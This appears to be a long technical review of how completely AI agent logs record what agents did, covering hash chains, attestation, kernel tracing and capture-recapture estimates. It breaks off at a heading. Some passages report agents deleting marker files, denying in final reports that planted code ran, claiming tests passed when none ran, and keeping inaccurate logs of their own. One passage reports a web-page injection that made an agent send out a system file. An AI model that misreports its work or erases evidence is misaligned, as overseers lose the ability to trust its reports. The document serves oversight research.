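If a forger later changes $40 to $400 in line 1, that line's fingerprint becomes 91d4. Line 2 still contains 7c1e, so the check fails. The forger can repair this by putting 91d4 into line 2, which changes line 2's fingerprint, and then updating line 3 to match. The file is consistent again, but its last fingerprint is no longer 2f90. Deleting line 2 works similarly. The forger recalculates line 3, which leaves a consistent two-line log.

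Catching this requires information stored where the forger cannot reach it. Halo-record has an outside party periodically store the number of records and the latest fingerprint. If that party holds "3" and "2f90", both forgeries can be detected. A forger can still rewrite, undetected, any records added since the outside party last stored these values.

The log never recorded the refund's entry in the payments database or the confirmation email, so no fingerprint depends on them. Every check still passes, because the chain is consistent and the outside party has the right count and the right last fingerprint. The log contains three of the five events that happened, so its completeness is 0.6. Zorz also points out that a chain cannot prove that somebody wrote every record.

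Attestation adds a signature. A component with a private key computes a fingerprint, for example of the program it is running or of the log's last line, and signs it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this component signed that fingerprint. A signature on 2f90 would prevent a forger without the key from passing off a recalculated log as the original, but it would be just as valid if the refund had never been logged. Attesting to the program has a similar limit. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) points out that although some processors can attest to the code running in a protected area, that code can still take an unauthorised sequence of actions.

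Some industry requirements cover only integrity. Kuan told Zorz that standards such as AIUC-1 now require tamper-evident logging at run time. The three-line log would be tamper-evident if an outside party held its count and last fingerprint, but it would still lack the refund.

### A proof of completeness

Rhodes and Kang, who work at the company AlphaBitCore, try to guarantee that all of an agent's state changes reach the log. Their design is for regulated settings such as finance, where a firm may have to show that its agent acted within its authority and that the records are complete.

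They describe an execution as three objects. The contract states on whose behalf the agent acts, what it may do, which policy applies and for how long. The event stream is a signed, hash-linked record of what happened, in which each event also lists the events it follows from. The replay context holds what is needed to rerun the execution, including the model version, a hash of the memory, the tools' formats, the random seeds and the external inputs, such as the text a tool returned.

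The design splits the work among separate components:

1. The planner, which is the language model, proposes an action. The design does not trust it.
2. The gateway compares the proposal with the contract and signs a decision to allow or deny it.
3. The effector carries out allowed actions. It alone has the credentials to change anything.
4. The recorder signs each event and adds it to the chain.

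For the refund, the contract might allow payments of up to $50 on this order. The model proposes $40, and the gateway allows it. The effector sends the recorder an event describing the refund, waits for a signed acknowledgement, and only then writes to the payments database.

A validator later checks the three objects. It tests whether a valid contract authorised the run, whether the gateway allowed each action with an effect, whether any effect followed a denial, whether the signatures and hashes match, and whether the replay context agrees with the events. If all the checks pass, the gateway can issue a signed certificate.

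None of these checks finds an event that is missing from the stream, as Rhodes and Kang acknowledge. If the gateway denied a trade and the agent made it anyway without a record, the validator would accept the run. They class this as a failure of trace completeness, not as a breach of the rule against effects after a denial.

The argument therefore assumes completeness, and a lemma gives conditions under which this assumption holds. It holds if only the effector's credentials can commit a persistent change within a declared boundary, the effector must obtain a signed acknowledgement before each change, and nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key. Every change then goes through the effector, which cannot proceed without an acknowledgement that nobody can forge, so the recorder must have sealed an event for each change before it happened.

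The mathematics is simple, as Rhodes and Kang more or less acknowledge. The lemma is useful because it replaces the question of whether a trace is missing events, which nobody can answer by searching the trace, with the question of who has write access. A security team can, for example, list every account with write access to a payments database and remove all but one.

*OpenKedge* (2026) has a similar rule that permits an execution only if it produces a verifiable log entry linked to its cause. In both designs, logging comes before action or is a condition of it. AgentTrace makes the opposite choice and has the opposite drawback. With these two designs, the shop cannot pay refunds when the recorder is down.

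### What breaks the lemma

Each condition can fail in an ordinary deployment:

| Condition | How the refund agent could break it |
|---|---|
| Only the effector's credentials can change the payments database | The refund script has its own database password |
| The effector gets an acknowledgement before each change | It gets one acknowledgement for a script that makes several changes |
| No other credentials work | An old administrator password still works, and the agent has access to it |
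| The recorder's signing key is safe | Somebody with the key forges an acknowledgement |

The script's own password is probably the most common case, because each program normally gets its own credentials. To satisfy the lemma, the shop would have to take away the script's password and send each of its writes through the effector. For a script with dozens of writes, this may mean rewriting it.

The lemma also doesn't cover a database that the shop forgot to include in the declared boundary, or anything the agent can change without credentials. Rhodes and Kang's completeness assumption covers both external effects and persistent changes, but the lemma is stated only for persistent changes. The confirmation email is arguably an external effect. Mail servers usually require a password, so the same reasoning could extend to the email if only the effector had that password. It could not extend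 to a request to a public website, which needs no password and could still send out a customer's data. Blocking such requests would require controlling the network as well as the credentials.

When all the conditions hold, the lemma would ensure a record of each state change inside the boundary, but not of the memory read or the order lookup. It also would not rule out false events. The recorder seals the event before the change, so if the effector crashes in between, the log will contain a refund that never happened. A reader would have to check the payments database to find out.

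The design also assumes that each step declares everything it depended on, including what it read. Rhodes and Kang construct an example in which a step reads a hidden input and all the checks pass, but a replay gives a different result. The validator cannot detect the omission from the trace, so the design does not measure whether the declarations are complete. The declaration is also closer to "use" than to "depend-on". A shop could meet the assumption by saving the model's whole input at every step and still not know which item had determined the account number.

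Rhodes and Kang put all this into a bound on how likely an attacker is to get a faulty run accepted:

P(accepted but faulty) ≤ ε_crypto + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

Here ε_crypto is the chance of breaking the signatures or hashes, which is negligible. The other three terms are the chances of an unrecorded effect, an undeclared dependency and a recorder clock that runs backwards. The bound also assumes a single gateway and recorder whose keys are safe. If there is a 1 percent chance of an unrecorded effect, the bound cannot be lower than 1 percent, however strong the signatures are. Rhodes and Kang do not estimate any of these three terms for a real deployment. If an attacker already has a working password, the chance of an unrecorded effect is presumably much closer to 1 than any average rate.

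They ran 10,000 trials of each of two kinds of attack, and the validator rejected every faulty trace and no sound one. One kind altered, reordered or deleted events after the recorder had sealed them. The other made the effector write without the gateway's approval, and the validator caught these writes because they still appeared in the trace. Neither kind tested the lemma. That would take attacks with stolen credentials, which they left for a later paper. They note that the results confirm that the mechanism works but do not establish its security.

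On one computer, the prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per execution compared with calling the tool directly. The time for a single action rose from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds (66 percent), and the time for a batch of 50 parallel actions rose from 61.2 to 63.9 milliseconds (4.4 percent). An agent often waits seconds for its model, so the user would be unlikely to notice the difference. Reorganising credentials is likely to be a larger burden than the delay, but the measurements don't include that work.

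A valid certificate also doesn't show that the contract was good. If the shop's contract lets the agent choose the account, a refund to an outdated account that the agent took from memory would pass every check.

### Privacy and storage

A more complete trace contains more data that customers would rather not have copied. OpenTelemetry gives this as a reason for leaving content out by default, along with storage costs, regulation, and the need to give different people access to operational data and user data. For example, an engineer investigating slow refunds doesn't need to see account numbers.

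OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems store content elsewhere and put only a reference in the trace when volume or sensitivity is a concern. The engineer then sees the timings, and an auditor with separate permission can open the content. This seems the best of the proposed solutions for provenance, because nothing is lost while the content exists. If a customer has the right to have their data erased, the shop can delete the content and leave its hash in the log, so the chain can still be verified. But after that, nobody can replay the step or judge whether the evidence supported the reply.

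Other proposals keep less. Halo-record stores a hash of each value and a redacted summary. Paduraru and colleagues keep identifiers, hashes and redacted parameters from the system's state. For a redacted field, Aryan and Ekaputra store a redaction marker and the name of the redaction profile, but not the value.

How much a hash preserves depends on what the harness hashes. If it hashes the account number as a separate field in both the memory item and the script call, the two hashes match, and a reader can recover the dependency without seeing the number. If it hashes the whole memory item as one block of text, that hash won't match the one in the script call. A marker alone shows only that there was a value. A reader can't judge "support" in any of these cases without the original contents.

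Hashing also offers little protection when a value has few possibilities. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million, and an ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes and find the match. Using a secret key in the hash prevents this, as long as the key stays secret. The redaction in halo-record has a different weakness. It looks for common formats of secrets and personal data, so it could miss an address that a customer typed in the middle of a complaint.

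Storage is the weaker objection for a business of moderate size. Rhodes and Kang report that a standard trace of eight events compresses to about 1.1 kilobytes, so 10,000 executions a day kept for 30 days would take about 330 megabytes. Their paper is inconsistent about whether the figure includes the captured inputs. In the section with the measurements, they exclude the inputs and estimate that long ones could make the traces 10 to 100 times larger, which would bring the total to roughly 3 to 33 gigabytes. Keeping the logs for six months, as the AI Act will require of high-risk systems, would multiply these totals by about six.

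Long runs are more of a problem because the harness usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If each step adds one page and the trace stores the full input each time, a run of 100 steps takes 5,050 pages. Storing each page once and referring to it by its hash takes 100 pages plus the references, without losing any information.

The harder conflict is over who may read the trace. Rhodes and Kang mention certificates that would prove a run valid without revealing its trace, but leave them as future work, and Wang and colleagues list privacy-aware auditing among the field's open challenges. Until such methods exist, an auditor who wants to check where the refund agent got an account number will usually need access to customers' data.

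## Comparing a trace with an independent record of the same run

Few deployments will meet every condition of Rhodes and Kang's lemma, but a developer can still measure how much a trace leaves out by recording the same run twice. The test has four steps:

1. Decide which events count, for example all state changes.
2. Run the agent with a second recorder that captures those events without relying on the harness.
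3. Match each event in the second record with an event in the trace.
4. Count the events that have no match.

For the refund agent, the second record could combine the payments database's transaction log, the mail server's log and the memory store's version history. Together they contain three state changes: the refund (6), the email (7) and the memory write (9). Only the memory write has a match in the trace. Completeness is again 1/3, but this time the shop finds the two missing events by comparing the records instead of starting from a full list of events.

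If the second record is exhaustive, a state change that appears only in the trace never happened and counts towards the false-event rate.

### Choosing the reference

A witness is any log or state record that independently captures some of an agent's actions. It can serve as the reference in a completeness test only if it captures every event of interest.

| Reference | What it captures | What it leaves out |
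|---|---|---|
| The test environment's own ledger | Every action that the environment carries out | Anything outside the environment |
| A workflow engine's log | Every step that the engine starts | What happens inside a step |
| The operating system's record | Processes, files and connections on one machine | Which tool call was responsible, and events on other machines |
| The end state | Changes that last until the end of the run | Reads, and changes that the agent later undid |

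A ledger such as Theodoro's gives an exact count, but someone has to build an environment that carries out every action itself, which usually limits this method to tests.

The end state is the easiest reference to obtain, but also the weakest. If the refund agent paid the wrong account, reversed the payment and then paid the right one, the final balances would match those of a single correct refund. In Theodoro's recorded sessions, 38 to 41 percent of actions left nothing in the end state. That share is high partly because many tasks involved correcting or deleting earlier work.

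Agents can also destroy evidence of what ran. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) planted a Python file in agents' workspaces under the name of a standard module, so that an ordinary import could run it. When the planted code ran, it wrote a marker file. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every file created, changed, renamed or deleted. The code ran in 62 of 90 trials, and in 10 of those the agent later deleted or overwrote the marker. In one other trial, the code never ran but the agent saved its own report at the marker's location, so a check for the file would have wrongly counted the code as having run.

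For agents that run programs, the operating system is usually the most informative reference. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) ran coding agents in a small virtual machine and recorded the network traffic and system calls (requests to the operating system, such as to open a file) of every process the agents started. In a citation-checking task, the agent's trace had a single entry for a short piece of code that connected to the Crossref database 35 times to look up seven titles.

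This kind of record also depends on what its designers chose to log. Bühler and colleagues leave out frequent calls, such as reads and writes on a file that is already open, because the call that opened the file already named it. Their log can therefore serve as a reference for which files a process opened, but not for how many times it wrote to them.

### Matching the events

Matching is easy if both records carry the same identifier. The harness could pass a call's identifier to the refund script, which could store it with the payment. Without a shared identifier, a program has to compare contents and times. If the agent pays the same customer two $40 refunds within a minute and the trace contains only one, the program could detect that a refund is missing, but perhaps not which one.

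*WOOTdroid* (Althaus, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compares two records of system calls on Android phones, one from its own tracer, WDSys, and one from ftrace, a general-purpose Linux tracer. The logs had no shared identifiers and used different clocks. Althaus and colleagues aligned the clocks and joined ftrace's separate entries for the start and end of each call. They then matched each ftrace event to the first unmatched WDSys event with the same process, type of call and arguments. They left out "clone" calls because they could not tell individual clone calls apart.

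If matching is too strict, one real event can be counted as both missing from the trace and falsely recorded in it, which makes the trace look worse than it is. Looser matching can pair a trace entry with a different real event and hide a gap. Theodoro found that matching records by their effects instead of by exact identifiers could also spoil an estimate of how many actions no log had recorded.

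### When the reference is incomplete too

Neither Android tracer was a perfect reference, so Althaus and colleagues compared each with everything that the two had recorded between them. Their measure is the unique event rate (UER), the share of this combined total that only one tracer recorded:

UER of A = |A − B| / |A ∪ B|

In their example, tracers A and B record 100 distinct events between them. A has a UER of 0.5 and B has a UER of 0.1, so 50 events appear only in A's log, 10 appear only in B's, and 40 appear in both. A therefore recorded 90 events and B recorded 50. In general, the share of all the distinct events that one tracer recorded is 1 minus the other tracer's UER.

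Althaus and colleagues ran both tracers at once on 100 popular apps while a program fed 1,000 inputs to each app. The mean UER was 37.75 percent for WDSys and 4.27 percent for ftrace, so WDSys recorded about 95.7 percent of the combined total and ftrace about 62.3 percent. WDSys therefore recorded about 54 percent more events than ftrace. The paper reports this as 33 percent more, but that figure is the difference between the two rates, in percentage points of the combined total.

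The method also works for an agent's trace. The refund trace has eight events and the three outside logs have three in total. The memory write is in both, so there are ten distinct events. The trace has a UER of 0.7 and the outside logs have a UER of 0.2. The trace therefore contains 1 − 0.2, or 0.8, of the combined events. The outside logs are far less complete than the trace, but they contain the two events it lacks.

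This share equals completeness only if the two records together include every event. In the example with tracers A and B, suppose another 20 events happened that neither recorded. Both UERs would stay the same, but A's completeness would be 90/120, or 0.75, instead of 0.9. Missed matches make the share too low instead. If 10 of the 40 shared events failed to match, the combined total would rise to 110 and A's share would fall to 0.82.

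Running the tracers together may also have affected the result, because ftrace overwrites old entries when events arrive faster than a reader can collect them, and a second tracer adds to the phone's load. Working out how many events both records missed requires further assumptions about how each one loses events.

### Short-lived processes

ExecWeave, a cross-layer observer built by Wong and Chen, records an agent's reports and the machine's activity separately and labels any link between them.

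Its portable recorder polls the system, listing the running processes and open connections at regular intervals, so it can miss a process that starts and ends between two polls. To measure how often this happens, Wong and Chen wrote a test program that launched a short-lived process at a random point in the polling cycle and opened a network connection for about as long. A separate receipt, used as the reference, recorded the process's number and actual duration. They repeated the test 30 times for each of 48 combinations of duration and polling interval.

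The table gives six of these combinations. The last column gives the predicted chance of catching a process, assuming polls come exactly on time. This is the process's duration divided by the polling interval, up to a maximum of 1.

| Median duration of the process | Polling interval | Processes caught, of 30 | Connections caught, of 30 | Processes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 | 19 | 25 |
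| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 36 ms | 50 ms | 17 | 20 | 22 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 | 21 | 18 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 | 13 | 16 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The prediction is roughly right except at the shortest interval, where the recorder caught 18 processes instead of the predicted 25. Wong and Chen note that scheduling delays can make the real gap between polls longer than the configured interval. A script that writes one refund to a database could easily finish within tens of milliseconds, so its absence from a polled record would be weak evidence that it never ran.

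### Linking a command to a process

Recording a process doesn't necessarily show which tool call started it. ExecWeave has an optional rule for inferring this. After the agent issues a command, ExecWeave searches for compatible processes for up to three seconds, stopping earlier if the call finishes or the agent issues another command. A process is compatible if, for example, it runs a program with the same name. ExecWeave adds a link only if it finds exactly one candidate, and it labels the link as inferred and not causal.

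This avoids guessing between visible candidates, but it cannot account for a process the recorder missed. Suppose the refund agent runs its script with Python, the script finishes in 16 milliseconds, and the trace has no entry for the end of the call. One second later, the harness starts another Python program to back up the agent's memory. A recorder that polls every 500 milliseconds would miss the script about 97 percent of the time. When it did, the backup program would be the only candidate, and ExecWeave would link it to the refund call. A reader could then mistake the files the backup copied for effects of the refund.

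Wong and Chen tested both situations with artificial event streams. When several compatible processes were present, the rule added no link, while a rule that always chose the nearest process added false links. When they removed the true process and left one compatible but wrong process, the rule could link the command to the wrong one. A simpler rule that compared only the program's path did equally well on these streams. Wong and Chen do not report how often the rule makes wrong links in real runs.

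ExecWeave also recorded one real run, in which a group of agents built with the AutoGen framework used a language model on the same computer. It linked three agents to the same process, because they all ran inside the framework's process. The process number therefore could not show which of them had acted.

### Tracing in the kernel

Instead of polling, a recorder can have the kernel, the core of the operating system, report each event as it happens. A common way to do this on Linux is eBPF, which runs a small program inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) compares several recording methods and finds that only eBPF fully satisfies its criteria for efficiency, visibility and safety.

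AgentSight, by Zheng and colleagues, uses eBPF to record system events and to read the agent's exchanges with its model where they are unencrypted. It then links a model's response to later events using three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether a filename, address or command in the response reappears in the event.

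In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, which covered the attack from the first web request to the transfer of the file. In another test, a team of six coding agents produced 3,153 events after merging. Completeness cannot be calculated from these counts because neither run had a second record to compare them with. Zheng and colleagues argue that no system action can escape monitoring in the kernel, but they did not test this claim or measure how often AgentSight's links are wrong.

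The Android comparison gives some reason for doubt. WDSys also uses eBPF, yet ftrace recorded events apparently missing from the WDSys trace. These made up 4.27 percent of the combined total, though some may be matching errors.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared an eBPF recorder with Langfuse, which traces events inside an agent's application. In the test scenario, an agent's script wrote a file, another process renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring program later read it. Langfuse recorded the agent's application but not this chain. The eBPF recorder reconstructed the chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two recorder versions and two computers.

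Cui and colleagues had planned the chain in advance, so they knew what a complete record would contain. But repeating one chain 120 times shows only that the recorder is consistent, not how many other chains it would record. They acknowledge that the recorder misses files that a program maps into memory and some asynchronous operations. The recorder also adds a link from every finished process to its parent, even if the parent never used the result. This makes sense for a security investigation, but it would raise the false-edge rate of a provenance graph.

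### The cost of observation

A recorder that slows the agent down is harder to leave running, and it may change the run that it is supposed to record. The measured costs differ enormously:

| Recorder | Method | Workload | Added run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExecWeave | Polling | Short job with files and processes (0.09 s) | 408.8% |
| ExecWeave | Polling | Medium job (1.3 s) | 85.2% |
| ExecWeave | Polling | Long job (4.1 s) | 62.3% |
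| AgentSight | eBPF | Claude Code studying a code repository (128 s) | 3.4% |
| AgentSight | eBPF | Claude Code writing code (23 s) | 4.9% |
| AgentSight | eBPF | Claude Code compiling a repository (92 s) | 0.4% |
| Agent-Warden | eBPF | 1,000 cycles of process and file operations | 0.2–3.5% |

ExecWeave's figures are medians over 30 pairs of runs for the short and medium jobs and 10 pairs for the long one. Part of the overhead is fixed, so the percentage falls as the job gets longer, but the added time still rises, from about 0.4 seconds for the short job to 2.6 seconds for the long one. The recorder also produced 12.4 megabytes of records for a run of less than seven seconds.

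ExecWeave's jobs did not involve a language model. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would probably slow down by a much smaller percentage, which may explain part of AgentSight's advantage. Waiting for a model cannot explain Agent-Warden's low figures, because they also come from an artificial workload of file and process operations. Kernel tracing therefore seems to slow jobs down much less than this form of polling, although nobody has compared the three recorders on the same machine and workload.

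AgentSight's exact percentages are not very reliable because Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with the recorder and three times without. When Bühler and colleagues ran 12 agent tasks ten times in each condition, the standard deviation of the running time was between 7 and 85 percent of the median. They found no significant slowdown on any task, and in eight of the 12 the median run was faster with monitoring. They calculate that detecting differences as small as those they observed would take between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition. For agents that mostly wait for a model, the slowdown from kernel tracing is probably small compared with the normal variation between runs, but its exact size is uncertain.

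### Logs that agents write themselves

Asking the agent to keep its own log takes much less work. *Agentic Orchestration and Orchestration of Agents* (Rinderle-Ma, Mangler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated room in which an agent reads light and movement sensors and adjusts a lamp.

The experiment had four set-ups. In two, the agent ran the whole task for 72 seconds, which represented 12 hours, and was told to log every tool it used. The agent received a general request for sensible lighting in one of these and explicit rules in the other. In the remaining two set-ups, a workflow engine ran the process, called the agent only to choose a brightness, and wrote the log. The independent record was the log kept by the sensor and lamp services.

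The table gives the mean difference between the two logs' event counts over ten runs with the model Gemma 4 31B, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Who wrote the log | Agent's instructions | Difference in lamp changes | Difference in sensor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | General request | 6.1 (13.1) | 35.4 (31.9) |
| Agent | Explicit rules | 1.3 (4.2) | 106.1 (118.2) |
| Workflow engine | General request | 0 | 0 |
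| Workflow engine | Explicit rules | 0 | 0 |

Rinderle-Ma and colleagues conclude that software around the agent should always do the logging. The standard deviations are too large to tell whether explicit rules improved or worsened the agent's log, but both versions of the log were unreliable. The engine's perfect scores are less surprising, since it made the service calls it logged.

Rinderle-Ma and colleagues compared only the number of events of each type because the logs had different timestamps and identifiers for the same event. This can hide errors, since an agent that left out one sensor check and invented another would have a difference of zero. They also caution that their experiments are initial and don't compare different prompts.

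The summaries that agents write at the end of a task are even less complete. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared these summaries with the harness's log in 5,115 coding sessions. On average, a summary mentioned 9.4 percent of the session's tool calls. This is partly because summaries are supposed to be short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary contained four claims.

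False claims are more serious than omissions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich manually checked 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle and found support in the log for only 36 percent. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log contained only text searches of the test files. A language model that judged the same claims was a poor substitute for manual checking. It found 67 percent supported and agreed with the human verdict only 56 percent of the time.

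An unsupported claim is not always false, because the harness's log may itself be incomplete, as it is for the refund agent's confirmation email.

Yang and colleagues had a stronger reference, because their monitor was outside the agent's environment. Of the 62 trials in which the planted code ran, 49 ended without any mention of the security problem. Three final reports denied that the code had run, including one from a trial with 19 recorded executions. Such problems also occur in ordinary use. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58 percent of misalignment episodes.

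### Events beyond the recorder's reach

A recorder on the shop's computer cannot capture what happens on other computers. According to Wong and Chen, local records can establish that a program contacted a remote tool, but not what the tool then did. If an outside company processed the refunds, the shop's record would show a connection to that company, but only the company could confirm that the payment had reached its database. Matching the company's records with the trace would be much easier if both stored the same identifier.

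The same limit applies to a model that runs on a provider's servers. The shop can record its request, the response and whatever else the provider returns, but not the processes on the provider's machines. If the provider runs a search or some code before it replies, the trace includes that work only if the provider reports it. Bühler and colleagues note that some providers also return the model's reasoning in encrypted form.

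Some local events are also hard to observe. If the harness has already loaded the agent's memory, reading an item from it may not involve a system call. The operating system's record would then lack the memory read (2), even though the harness's trace contains it. This is one reason to compare a trace with several independent records instead of treating the operating system's record as definitive.

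A good score may also not carry over to later runs. If the refund agent called each tool separately during the test but later combined operations in scripts, the later traces would be less detailed. A developer would have to repeat the test whenever the agent's tools, model or typical tasks changed.

*A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed*, an essay by the developer of an open-source tracing tool, suggests labelling the important facts in a trace according to the evidence for them. Two of the labels are "missing", for an expected event that is absent, and "unknown", for a question that can't be answered from the available data. If the shop had its own payments database and found no entry for the refund, the entry would be "missing". If an outside company held the database, whether the refund was entered would be "unknown".

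## Estimating actions that no log recorded

Comparing two records or checking a hash chain cannot reveal an event that is missing from every record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that no field in a log reveals an entry that was never written.

Ordinary faults can cause such gaps. OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency* explains how its Collector, a program that receives and forwards log records, can lose data. The Collector holds unsent records in memory and by default retries for up to five minutes. If the destination stays down longer, the Collector drops the oldest records, and if its queue fills up first, it drops new ones. If the Collector crashes, it loses everything in memory. Operators can have it save the queue to disk, but it still loses records if the disk fills up or an outage lasts too long.

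Suppose the Collector is down while the refund agent makes a payment and then reverses it. Neither action appears in the logs, and the two cancel out in the final balance. Nobody can recover what these actions were, but under some conditions we can estimate how many there were.

### Counting a hidden population

The method is called capture-recapture. The National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* describes its simplest form, in which researchers mark one sample of a population and later take a second sample. If a tenth of the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake.

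Lists of names can take the place of catches. Gargiulo's *All is Not Lost with Incomplete Datasets* describes a project on the armed conflict in Colombia that drew on 112 databases from 44 organisations. Using the overlaps between them and other corrections for missing data, the project estimated that 40 to 55 percent of the violence was missing from the records, on average across the four types of violence it studied. The United States checks its census in a similar way, by interviewing people again in a sample of areas. According to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), 5.8 percent of the people in the 2020 follow-up survey were missing from the census.

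Theodoro applies the method to agents' actions and knows of no earlier attempt to count unlogged actions this way. One list comes from the telemetry, the logs software produces as it runs. The other comes from the end state, which here includes sent messages. Suppose after one day the shop finds 60 actions in both lists, 40 only in the telemetry and 6 only in the end state.

| | In the end state | Not in the end state | Total |
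|---|---|---|---|
| In the telemetry | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not in the telemetry | 6 | 4 (estimated) | 10 |
| Total | 66 | 44 | 110 |

The end state shows 60 of the 100 actions in the telemetry, or 60 percent. If it also shows 60 percent of the actions that the telemetry missed, the 6 it shows are part of a group of 10, so 4 actions are in neither list. The general formula is:

unseen actions = (end state only × telemetry only) / both = 6 × 40 / 60 = 4

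The estimated total is 110, which supplies the missing denominator for completeness. The telemetry contains 100 of an estimated 110 actions, or 0.91.

### The independence assumption

The formula assumes that the end state is as likely to show an action that the telemetry missed as one that the telemetry recorded. The shop cannot check this assumption from the three counts, because they would be 60, 40 and 6 whether or not it held. If the end state showed only 30 percent of the missed actions, there would be 20 missed actions and a total of 120. If it showed all of them, the total would be 106.

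*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) explains that, in population size estimation generally, models that fit the observed data equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. The identifying assumption therefore needs a justification from outside the data.

Researchers usually justify assuming that the lists are independent by how the lists were made. The Census Bureau keeps its survey operationally separate from the census and compiles a new list of addresses for it. It also allows for groups, such as renters, whose chance of being included differs from other people's in both counts. *Prevalence of heroin and methamphetamine male users in the northern Taiwan, 1999–2002* uses the same formula as the refund example, with prison and hospital lists. Its justification is that the prison cases were effectively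 a random sample of drug users, which makes a correlation with the hospital list less likely. For an agent, the equivalent argument would be that whether the telemetry loses a record doesn't depend on what the action was.

### What the interval adds

A single figure of 110 hides how uncertain it is. To get a 95 percent interval, Theodoro tries every whole number from the observed count upwards and keeps the totals that explain the data nearly as well as the best one. A total N stays in the interval if

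ℓ(N) ≥ ℓ(best N) − 1.92 × φ

where ℓ is the logarithm of the likelihood and φ measures how much more the agent's sessions differ from one another than chance would produce. The minimum value of φ is 1, which gives an interval of 106 to 116 for the example. If the sessions varied twice as much as chance predicts, φ would be 2 and the interval would be 106 to 120.

The lower end is the number of actions the shop has already found, so these data do not rule out that the two lists together include every action. If φ is 1, the completeness of the telemetry is between 0.86 (100/116) and 0.94 (100/106). This range allows for chance but not for the possibility that the independence assumption is wrong.

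### A test with real telemetry loss

Theodoro built a test system to measure how often such intervals contain the true count (the interval hit rate). Two programs, called originators, replayed recorded agent sessions, making each tool call at its recorded time. One sent its calls through a gateway and the other bypassed it. Both reached the same service, whose ledger gave the true number of actions. The estimator had no access to the ledger.

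The system had three sources of evidence about which actions occurred: the spans in which each originator recorded its own calls, the receiving side's access log, and the end state. The spans and the access log travelled through separate relays. The end state held no evidence of about two-fifths of the actions.

In the main condition, the test software killed both relays together and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. No code deliberately dropped records, and all the logging software ran on its default settings. Each run lasted about two minutes and contained 316 to 353 actions. On average, the spans missed 19 percent of actions and the access logs missed 30 percent.

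| Condition | Runs planned | Runs usable | Average share of actions in no log | Intervals containing the true count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 60 | 58 | 0% | 58 |
| Both relays killed together and restarted | 300 | 277 | 6.8% | 269 |
| Separate relay outages, and one originator killed for good | 60 | 51 | 2.9% | 49 |

Theodoro fixed the estimator and the pass mark before the 420 runs. The main condition would pass if the lower end of the hit rate's 95 percent confidence range was at least 90 percent. The hit rate was 269 of 277, or 97.1 percent, with a confidence range of 94.4 to 98.5 percent. The median interval was 32 actions wide, and the median error of the estimate was 3.9 actions.

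The result is less clear if the 23 excluded runs count as failures. The hit rate is then 269 of 300, or 89.7 percent, and its range of 85.7 to 92.6 percent extends above and below the pass mark. Counting them all as failures is probably too harsh, because most were excluded for late calls or similar timing faults, and the test laptop's power log links most of them to times when it was asleep or on battery. Twenty of the excluded runs left full records, and the interval contained the true count in 19 of them. Counting those 19 as hits gives 288 of 300, although Theodoro did this analysis only after seeing the main result.

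The fault-free runs mainly confirm that the method does not report missing actions when there are none. In one of these runs, the estimator failed to return an answer even though the logs were complete, and the scoring rules counted this as a success. Theodoro later corrected the software.

All of this evidence comes from one author and one test system, with one pattern of outage in each condition. The runs also drew on only 216 recorded sessions, from two families of models, and each run used 24 of the 72 sessions in its pool. Results from runs that share sessions may be correlated, in which case the 277 runs provide less evidence than 277 independent runs would. The result would still pass if they were equivalent to only a quarter as many independent runs. Theodoro estimates that the fraction is about a third, but the data are also compatible with less than a seventh.

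Replay also limits the result because a live agent might have repeated a call after losing a reply, whereas a recording continues regardless. The live test also didn't include any tampering with the logs. Theodoro chose the estimator and the main condition after a pilot on the same system, which may have favoured the method. However, the registered prediction was that the hit rate would miss the pass mark, so the mark was probably not chosen to be easy.

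### Why the end state matters

The table compares several ways of counting the actions in the 277 usable runs of the main condition. The last two methods give a number without an interval, so they succeed only if the number is exactly right.

| Method | Runs in which it contained the true count | Median error, in actions |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry and end state, with the widened interval | 269 | 3.9 |
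| Telemetry and end state, with a standard textbook interval | 250 | 4.0 |
| Sequence counter | 34 | 14.3 |
| Spans and access logs, without the end state | 10 | 50.7 |
| All distinct actions in any log | 2 | 22.0 |
| The agent's own trace, taken as complete | 0 | 62.0 |

Capture-recapture without the end state did worse than counting every action that appeared in at least one of the three records. Both relays failed together, so the spans and the access logs lost many of the same actions. Suppose an outage removes the same 20 actions out of 100 from two logs that are otherwise complete. Both logs then contain the same 80 actions, so the formula estimates that none are missing. Capture-recapture might do better with logs whose relays fail independently, but this experiment did not test that.

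The textbook method used the same two lists and gave almost the same estimates, but its intervals contained the true count less often. Theodoro's more elaborate estimator therefore did better because its intervals were wider, with a median width of 32 actions instead of 24.

Counting the actions in the pooled logs, without estimating how many are missing, gives a safe minimum if no entry is false or duplicated. This count can also be accurate when little is missing. In the condition with separate outages, it was exactly right in 18 of 51 runs, and the estimate was closer to the true number in only 25.

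### Four ways to get a wrong count

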